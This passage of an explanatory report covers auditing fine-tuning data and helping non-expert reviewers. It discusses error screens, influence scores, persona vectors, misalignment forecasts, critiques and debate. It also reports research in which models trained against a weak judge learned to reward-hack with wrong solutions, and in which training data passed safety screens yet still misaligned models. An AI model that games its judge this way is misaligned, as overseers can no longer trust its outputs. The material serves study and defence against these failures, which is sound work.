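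When the open models flagged both the correct and the faulty version of a MEDEC text, they had quoted the faulty sentence far more often than chance would predict. This suggests they could often locate the relevant sentence without being able to judge whether it was true. A curator can test a candidate screen the same way by pairing rows that contain seeded errors with the original rows.

Omissions are even harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best of eight model judges caught 51.3% of MEDEC's errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. When the error was information missing from a clinical note, it caught 8.3% at a false alarm rate of 6.5%. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well made it flag more of both the good and bad MEDEC texts, but did not make it better at separating them. An otherwise correct nosebleed answer that omitted the advice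 to see a doctor would probably get past a judge like this unless a rubric required that advice.

### Current models

Newer models do far better on calculations. Nusrat tested 12 models in October 2026, and five caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with no more than 4% false alarms: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap with MEDEC is due to the task as well as the models, since a physics calculation comes with all its inputs and an official method, and most of the planted errors were large.

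Nusrat also tested a smaller error that is easier to accept. Hospitals calibrate a radiation beam slightly further from its source than the point where some patients receive it. The beam is stronger at the nearer point, and someone who forgets to correct for this sets the machine 3% to 6.5% too high. Nusrat planted the omission in 20 calculations. The three best models tested caught it every time when given the full working, but three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20. One of the weaker three, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, so a model that can apply the correction evidently won't always catch its omission in someone else's work. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when given only the final number.

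Hiding the working also made several weaker models flag more correct results. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, false alarms rose from 5% to 39%. A checker should therefore see the whole answer. Reviewers should also be suspicious of the corrections it proposes. In all 16 cases where Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged a result without seeing the working, the number it offered instead was wrong.

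### The screen in the example dataset

Applying some of the measured rates to the example dataset shows how its automatic screen compares with other checkers:

| Source of the rates | Wrong rows caught, of 500 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example screen | 350 | 475 | 42% |
| Range check, physics calculations | 185 | 475 | 28% |
| Best model judge, MEDEC | 257 | 950 | 21% |
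| Rules, chest X-ray reports | 428 | 2,318 | 16% |
| Trained model, chest X-ray reports | 489 | 57 | 90% |
| Lowest result among the five best models, physics calculations | 484 | 380 | 56% |

These rates come from different tasks, and none would carry over unchanged to a mixture of medicine, law and code. The best results come from narrow tasks with a definite answer. Before relying on any screen, a curator should test it on errors planted in examples from the dataset.

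With the example screen, specialists have 825 flagged rows to read. At 15 minutes a row this takes 206 hours, but the budget of 600 judgements allows only 150. If the screen works equally well in each field, the flags are worth much more in some fields than in others:

| Field | Flagged rows | Really wrong | Specialist hours | Minutes per error found | Wrong rows left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
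| Medicine | 252 | 56 (22%) | 63 | 68 | 24 |
| Law | 228 | 84 (37%) | 57 | 41 | 36 |
| Code security | 345 | 210 (61%) | 86 | 25 | 90 |
| Total | 825 | 350 (42%) | 206 | 35 | 150 |

Most of the medical flags are false because few medical rows are wrong. A curator who wants the most corrections for the money would start with code, but one who worries most about harm to patients might accept spending 68 minutes per medical error.

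Even if specialists read every row the screen flagged and corrected all 350 errors among them, the remaining error rate would be 0.6% in medicine, 1.2% in law and 3% in code, all above the 0.5% target. It would help if specialists also read the rows that ordinary reviewers flagged. If the reviewers and the screen missed errors independently, specialists would have about 1,070 rows to read in total, and only 90 wrong rows would escape both checks. The number that escape is probably higher, because a persuasive answer may well get past both.

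Finding the other 150 errors would mean reading all 9,175 unflagged rows, which would take nearly 2,300 hours, or about 15 hours for each error found. Nobody would do that, but a curator who reads none of those rows can't tell how well the screen works. Specialists who checked every flag would find 350 real errors whether the dataset had 500 wrong rows and the screen caught 70% of them, or it had 1,000 and the screen caught 35%. The number of false alarms would hardly differ either, at 475 in the first case and 450 in the second.

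A random sample of 300 unflagged rows would contain about 5 wrong rows in the first case and about 21 in the second. Checking that sample takes 75 hours, half the budget, and leaves time for 300 judgements on the flagged rows. Specialists should read both sets shuffled together, without knowing which rows the screen flagged, because they may read a row less carefully if they know it passed.

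## Ranking training examples by their effect on the model

Some wrong rows can do much more damage than others. An answer that misdates a statute by a year may never harm a user, but one that recommends aspirin for nosebleeds could. Correct rows can cause problems too, like the correct advice about keeping research data that made models worse at questions about privacy. An influence score estimates how much one training row changes a chosen behaviour of the trained model. A curator with too few specialists could use these scores to decide which rows the specialists read first.

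### How an influence score works

The direct way to measure a row's effect is to train the model with and without it. For the example dataset, this would take 10,001 training runs, and chance differences between runs would hide the effect of most rows. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate each row's effect from a single trained model.

The curator first has to express the behaviour as a number. Paulo and colleagues, who had fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, had the misaligned model answer each of 44 test questions ten times. Another model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 9, and the researchers compared each score with the average for that question. The comparison cancels out whatever the answers share, such as being in English, and isolates the model's tendency to give the worse ones.

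The next step is to compute two gradients. The behaviour gradient gives, for every weight in the model, how fast the behaviour number rises as that weight rises. The loss gradient gives the same information for the loss on the row, which is high when the model assigns the row's answer a low probability. Training on the row moves the weights in the opposite direction to the loss gradient. If that movement raises the behaviour number, the row promotes the behaviour.

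The other rows limit how far the weights can move. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data hold a weight in place and one row can hardly shift it. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian shrinks the movement accordingly:

influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the row's loss).

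In an invented model with two weights, the behaviour's gradient is (1, 2), and the loss curves four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first.

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the row's loss | (−3, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Influence if we ignore the curvature | 3 | 4 |
| Influence with the curvature | 3 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Row A has more influence than row B. Row B pushes on the weight that matters more for the behaviour, but the other training data keep that weight from changing much.

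A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, too many to store. Paulo and colleagues therefore trained only a small set of added weights and used an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. A method that needs less computation leaves out the Hessian and scores each row by the cosine similarity between the behaviour's gradient and the direction in which the row moves the weights. This method ranks the rows in the wrong order in the two-weight example, but it worked almost as well as EK-FAC in the researchers' experiments.

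### Unequal effects of bad career advice

To test the influence scores, Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the career-advice rows, retrained the model 12 times with different random settings, and measured misalignment again. They compared the scores with ratings from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| The 20% of rows removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
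| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The five-point drop is modest, but every remaining row was still bad advice. Removing the least influential rows probably raised the rate because those rows had been diluting worse ones. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points lower.

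Another experiment used a mixture of half good and half bad advice, which is a little closer to a real dataset. Each score's AUC was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad row higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and EK-FAC had 0.917. Yet removing the 20% of rows that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

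The AUC measures the whole ranking, but a filter uses only the top of it. All the rows WildGuard removed were bad, as were about 96% of those EK-FAC removed. So the two filters removed nearly the same number of bad rows, but EK-FAC removed more of the ones that strongly affected the model. WildGuard's near-perfect score is also largely due to how blatant the bad advice was. WildGuard would not distinguish a 21-day deposit deadline from a 45-day one.

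One of the most influential rows tells a customer-service worker to explain a three-year career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free introductory course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who wants advanced training in Scrum (a way of organising software teams). Paulo and colleagues had a model rate the rows on five qualities, including subtlety and potential for harm. Influential rows tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting rows by these ratings worked less well than selecting them by influence.

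This is a problem for curators because reviewers let through answers like the Scrum one. A ranking by influence on broad misalignment could place many subtle errors near the bottom, even though they still teach the model to answer badly in the field the data covers. Models trained on only the least influential fifth of the rows still gave bad advice in that field nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. Wang and colleagues had found that subtle errors caused slightly more broad misalignment than obvious ones, but they compared whole datasets of each kind, not rows within one dataset.

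The rankings also depend on the model. When the researchers trained the same model twice with different random settings, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. So a curator who sells one dataset to several developers can't give them all the same reliable ranking.

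### Tracing lost safety to ordinary data

Most real training data contain little that anyone would call harmful, but fine-tuning on them can still weaken a model's refusals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They computed gradients for only the last four blocks of a very small model, compressed the gradients, and processed the whole collection in about an hour on eight GPUs. They then compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the most similar examples.

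To measure safety, they attacked the retrained models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. These are the success rates of the attack on Llama 3.2 1B:

| Rows removed | Chosen by a language-model judge | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
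| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge scored how unsafe each row's content was. Removing rows by its scores stopped helping after 10%, presumably because the harmful rows were gone and further removals took out rows that supported safety. The gradient filter stayed useful up to 20%, where it also beat the judge on small Qwen and Olmo models, even though its scores came from a different, smaller model. Scores therefore seem to transfer better between models for removing a large block of rows than for finding the few worst ones.

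Oddly, the filter removed about 40% of the rows in two subsets about harmful requests, twice the overall rate, including plain refusals. The score probably depends partly on similarity of subject. The filter also favoured failed attempts to run code and simple word problems, but Reddy and colleagues present these patterns only as suggestive.

They tested whether insecure code rows had gradients closer to those of a misaligned model's harmful answers than matching secure rows did. In models that were already misaligned, the AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. In the original models, before the harmful training, it was 0.431 and 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. A curator might therefore have to train a misaligned model first to learn which rows would cause the misalignment.

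Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, which learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, identified the training examples responsible, and removing them before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Carefully prepared data can also cause this problem. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that training on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs, improved models in general but made them less robust to certain harmful requests.

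Rosser and Lee had much less success with broader behaviours. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, they tried probes, a language-model judge and several other methods, and the filtered datasets often did worse than datasets with rows removed at random. Refusal was the exception. A reader who tried to reproduce their starting measurements got a different figure for the base model, so the size of the result is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that filtering would work best on a specific behaviour that the model learns from a limited set of rows, because a tendency that runs through half the dataset, such as flattering users, can't be filtered out by removing a small group of rows.

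### Scoring rows with persona vectors

A cheaper way to audit data uses the model's internal features. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To make one, a researcher records a model's activations while it gives answers that show a trait, such as malice, and subtracts the average for answers that don't. The result is a direction for that trait, similar to the toxic persona feature. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out how it scores a training row:

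score = persona vector · (activations on the row's answer − activations on the model's own answer).

The model's own answer to the question serves as a baseline, since a row that matches what the model would have written anyway will hardly change the model. A faster version skips this baseline and uses only the row's activations. Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that both versions are rough approximations of an influence score. On 1,000 rows, the fast version took 57 seconds, the version with the baseline 142 seconds, and standard influence functions 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. At the same speeds, the 10,000-row example would take about 10 minutes, 24 minutes and more than three hours, respectively.

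The scores were tested on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Persona vectors worked well on bad medical advice and offensive opinions, which resemble the behaviour the test measured. They were much less reliable on mistakes in maths problems, where the fast version sometimes failed completely. The best method in these tests was a hybrid that computes a full influence score but uses the persona vector to represent the behaviour. The subtle errors a curator needs to find are probably more like the maths mistakes, since neither has a malicious tone.

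*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that answers written in the voice of an evil character shift a model much further along the "evil" vector than incorrect advice does. The ranking could therefore put a sabotaging contractor's answers near the top and an honest lawyer's mistake far below.

Kowal and colleagues trained a model on only the 5% of rows that the fast version scored as safest in a dataset of real conversations written by volunteers. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice instead of 2.3. The reduction in data is more impressive than the gain in safety, because both malice scores are very low.

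### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Influence scores and persona vectors require access to a model's weights or activations, which customers of closed models don't have. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can predict the damage from fine-tuning by reading the dataset. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, each with one misaligned option. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given kind of failure.

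Leading models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers did better by dividing the problem into four numbers:

- how often this failure appeared after fine-tuning in earlier experiments
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure
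- how strongly the dataset pushes towards whichever failure it encourages most
- how often the model already picks the misaligned option before training

An AI agent inspects 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows and writes a report, which another model scores to produce the two numbers about the dataset. A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier results, turns the four numbers into a probability. This forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 on datasets it had not seen and on models stronger than any it had learned from. In a test where half the cases were failures, it was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave less accurate probabilities with the same four numbers but still reached an AUC of 0.785, so most of the improvement came from the numbers themselves.

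Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to remove rows from a set of 1,000 ordinary conversations in UltraChat, a public dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, the models trained on the remaining rows showed the least added misalignment, with one tie among the four models tested. But the filter had mixed results when compared with deleting the same number of rows at random. In open conversations with an automated auditor, GPT-4.1's score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the margins of error overlapped.

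A forecast of this kind could help a developer choose between two candidate datasets, but the evidence for using it to pick out individual rows is weak. The researchers also haven't tested it on data like the example dataset. When they mixed bad rows into ordinary data, the bad rows made up at least 10% of the mix, twice the overall error rate in the example. An agent that reads 150 rows of the example dataset would see seven or eight wrong ones on average, and would have to recognise them as wrong.

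### What content screens miss

A content screen looks for harmful text, so it can miss wrong answers, which often contain none. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. When the model was trained on mildly wrong maths answers, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% when it was trained on the most absurd maths answers.

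The researchers then taught the model one false fact at a time, such as a false outcome of a news event. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the rows in any of these datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both tools flagged 76% to 99% of the rows in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice, so they were working as intended.

A model wrote two sets of training answers for each false fact. For the first set, it was instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the second, it was given a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true. Neither the instruction nor the description appeared in the training data. The instructed set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors for hallucination and dishonesty rose by similar amounts for both sets, so they detected that something was false but did not show which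 set would do more damage.

The damage did track how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training. Misalignment was highest in models that stated the falsehood while their activations continued to favour the truth. This is another reason to expect less broad harm from honest expert errors, since a model that never learned Virginia's deposit deadline has no correct figure to conflict with the 21 days. But a persona vector is also less likely to reveal such an error.

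A model can become misaligned by training on correct, harmless answers if a misaligned model wrote them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a "teacher" model misaligned and had it answer ordinary prompts. They used a strict filter to remove misaligned answers, then trained "students", fresh copies of the original model, on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B students that imitated the teacher's answers to a broad set of prompts still gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. When the teacher's answers were solutions to maths problems, the students' rate was 25.6%.

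In another version, the students trained on the correct reference solutions to the maths problems, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The misalignment rate was still 21.8%. Filtering the text could not have prevented this, because the text had nothing wrong with it. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of task the misalignment spreads to, while the data determine how much of it reaches the students. A curator who uses a model to draft answers therefore needs to test that model as well as its drafts, especially if it is a fine-tuned copy of the model that will train on them.

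Training data can also be deliberately designed to pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### Ranking the flagged rows

In the example dataset, the automatic screen flags 825 rows, of which 350 are wrong. Suppose the curator uses 150 of the 600 specialist judgements on randomly chosen unflagged rows, which leaves 450 for flagged rows. If specialists choose those rows at random, they will find about 191 errors and remove 55% of the harm the 350 errors would do.

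Now suppose that 70 of the 350 errors account for half of that harm, and that an influence ranking places all 70 among the first 450 rows but is otherwise no better than chance. The specialists then find about 211 errors, nearly the same number as before, but remove 75% of the harm because the errors they find include the most harmful ones.

A real ranking would be less accurate, and its usefulness depends on which behaviour the curator measures. A score for broad misalignment would rank the contractor's sabotage above the wrong deposit deadline. To find the rows behind a wrong deadline, the curator could measure how readily the model outputs "21 days" when a Virginian tenant asks about it. For a single fact, though, searching the dataset for "Virginia" and "deposit" may be enough, since Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple word matching traced facts to their source about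 as well as influence methods did. A high rank is a reason for a specialist to read the row before deciding whether to delete it.

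## Helping reviewers judge work beyond their expertise

Specialists can check 600 rows of the example dataset. Ordinary reviewers decide the other 9,400 and, working alone, miss more than half of the errors. If an AI model could help a layperson judge a medical answer almost as well as a doctor, the shortage of specialists would matter much less. Researchers in scalable oversight study this problem because they expect people to supervise models that know more than any specialist. A layperson who checks a model's medical answer is already supervising a model that knows more than they do. The methods are still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production.

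### Testing a method with laypeople and specialists

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of laypeople and that of specialists. Laypeople use the model to label the data, without help from specialists or their writings. Specialists then grade the result, and the laypeople revise their method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can rely on it where no specialist is available to grade the result.

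Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Four people per task chatted with an Anthropic model while they answered 100 multiple-choice questions. One task used exam questions, many of them specialised, and the other used questions about a long story that participants had five minutes to read. The questions had known answers, so no specialist had to grade the responses.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
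|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams clearly beat both the people and the model. However, participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real reviewers would not. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

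In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Those who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. But harder questions also take more messages, so this pattern alone is weak evidence for the explanation.

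A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. The exam questions had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone, guessing when they didn't know, must have known about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. Someone who answered the 43% and copied the model on the rest would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%,

almost exactly what the teams achieved. This assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. A gain of this kind requires no ability to judge the model's answers, and it disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

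The story questions are better evidence that assistance helps, because participants could not have known the answers beforehand. They asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story. But they could do this only because they had a text to check the answers against.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

The disputed question about ampules in Humanity's Last Exam also has a text that should settle it, the US pharmacy standard. Ampules are sealed glass containers that the user snaps open. The answer key allows one hour to use an opened ampule, but critics at FutureHouse read the standard as allowing an hour only for vials, which have a rubber stopper, and requiring ampules to be used immediately. A reviewer with no pharmacy training might have to decide whether to keep this question.

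A reviewer who compares the answer with its source must still be able to find the standard itself, because the regulator's slide deck blurs the difference. They must also be able to notice which container the rule names.

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do this kind of research. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had copied its answers.

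The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Many treated a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. A reviewer who found the one-hour limit in the pharmacy standard could easily reason the same way. Participants did show some judgement, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

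Recchia and colleagues don't take this as evidence against scalable oversight in general. They tested simple methods on lay judges and left out longer debates between models. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but a newer one would probably be right more often, which would make copying it even harder to beat.

### Breaking an answer into steps

Decomposition splits an answer into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time. For the ampule row, one claim is that the standard sets a one-hour limit, and another is that this limit covers ampules. A layperson with the standard open could confirm the first and reject the second.

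The reviewer must still be able to tell whether the list is complete. If a model writes the step as "the standard sets a one-hour limit for single-dose containers", it has merged the two claims, and the mistake is again easy to miss. GPT-4's research guidance, which gave six questions for each answer, had a similar weakness. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

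Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found more useful ways to divide the work. They asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. Some asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, to avoid seeing a persuasive wrong answer too early. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning, although that lesson comes from a 2022 model.

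*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the work among specialists instead. A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may be able to rule out the one heart condition among the options. These partial judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. The model's wrong answers will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if 5% of its answers match, about 15% are wrong. The estimate will be too low if specialists mostly rule out options that no model would choose.

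### Critiques and the real flaw

An AI critique of the ampule row might contain the objection that the one-hour limit covers only vials. The reviewer then doesn't have to find the suspect claim but must still check the objection against the standard. A wrong critique, such as one giving the limit as six hours, can be just as persuasive.

A critic can also correctly reject an answer but point to the wrong sentence, and a curator who follows its advice will then leave the mistake in place. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FindTheFlaws*, using five datasets of long answers and arguments in which specialists had checked the reasoning and recorded the errors. They asked eight models for a verdict and a description of the flaw behind it. Another model then compared each description with the specialists' notes. The verdict scores below are F1 scores for identifying correct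 answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Real flaw found, best model | Real flaw found, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |

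The experts' low scores on medical exam answers come from one clinician working on deliberately difficult questions, and a panel might have done better. The last row is more worrying for anyone who uses critiques. When an argument had the right conclusion about whether a program worked but a faulty reason for it, the best model found the fault only 40% of the time, and experts did worse. Scoring only the verdicts would miss this weakness. On graduate-level science answers, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at giving the right verdict but worse at finding the error. A curator who tests a critic by planting errors should therefore count a catch only if the critic identifies the error.

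Even a good critic helps only if the judge uses its criticism well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker third model judge whether it was correct. Giving the judge the critic's response as well as the solver's defence raised the judge's F1 score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five model combinations tested and had no clear effect in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

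In the three combinations that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked far less once they had a critique, summarising its objection as if it were testimony. Rebuttals between solver and critic added nothing measurable, so a single critique gives most of the benefit without the extra exchanges. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment used problems with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest two easy checks before using a critic: whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge, and whether the judge will check its claims.

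Reviewers lose part of the benefit of a critic if they stop checking rows themselves, and can lose all of it if they dismiss the critic's objections. Suppose the example dataset's screen also writes critiques, with the same 70% detection rate. If reviewers judge each row before seeing the critique, and either the reviewer or the critic can send the row to a specialist, together they miss about 90 of the 500 errors, assuming they miss errors independently. If reviewers always follow the critic, they miss 150. If they ignore every objection to a mistake they hadn't already noticed, they miss 300, as many as they would without the critic.

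Wrong critiques can leave the dataset worse than before. The screen wrongly flags 475 correct rows. A reviewer who accepted every flag and replaced each of those correct answers with a wrong one would fix at most 350 errors and create 475, raising the number of wrong rows from 500 to at least 625. Lay reviewers should therefore use critiques to decide which rows to escalate, and should rewrite an answer only if a source shows which answer is correct.

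Sharing one critique among several reviewers can also make their judgements less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI found no fault in its own critique, although one of the four people warned that it could be biased. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. Still, if a curator relies on disagreement to find doubtful rows, reviewers should record their own verdicts before seeing a shared critique.

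### Debate before a lay judge

In a debate about the ampule row, one model would defend the answer "one hour", another would defend "immediate use", and the reviewer would choose the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The reviewer doesn't need to know the pharmacy standard, but must recognise that the answer depends on its exact wording, not on which model argues more fluently.

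*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, which included 507 non-experts across several formats. The topics were little-known scientific developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. In the basic format, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

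Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but it did not make them reliable judges. Of 92 people, 53 (58%) answered correctly, and the 95% range of 47% to 67% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A curator who replaces lay judges with models should therefore test the models first and avoid panels of identical ones.

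In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace debate's problems to its competitive format, which rewards persuasion. They propose instead that two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, with either free to change its position. For the ampule row, that point would be whether the limit covers ampules, which a layperson could look up. On difficult specialist questions from three tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

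The method assumes that both models are honest. They can also agree on the wrong answer, which the judge will then usually accept. For example, two models that both learned the one-hour limit from the same slide deck might settle the dispute quickly but incorrectly.

Supporters of debate reply that tests of finished models miss its main benefit, which appears when developers train models on the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with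 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

The two-point gain is small, but the lack of a later collapse in accuracy would matter more in a field with no answer key, where the developer couldn't tell when to stop training. The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to go wrong in this way by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

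### Random and systematic errors

Even with help, reviewers will approve some wrong answers. How much this harms the trained model depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose several reviewers estimate a safe dose. All of them are 20 mg too high because they learned from the same outdated guideline, and their individual estimates also scatter around that figure by about 30 mg. If *m* reviewers make their estimates separately, the typical error of their average is

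√(shared error² + individual error² ÷ m).

One reviewer is typically off by 36 mg and the average of nine reviewers by 22 mg. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the error below 20 mg, because averaging cancels out their individual errors but leaves the error they share.

Similarly, in the earlier experiment with 12 topics, training on random wrong labels did less damage than training on labels that confused each topic with the one most like it. But random errors average out only in the model's most probable answer. If 70 of 100 rows on Virginia deposits give the correct deadline and the other 30 give scattered wrong numbers, a model that samples its answers according to their probabilities could still be wrong up to 30% of the time.

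Errors that survive review are likely to be systematic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training concentrates a model's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Models that share training data also tend to make similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that these mistakes grow more similar as models improve. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore help less and less.

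### Strong models trained on weak labels

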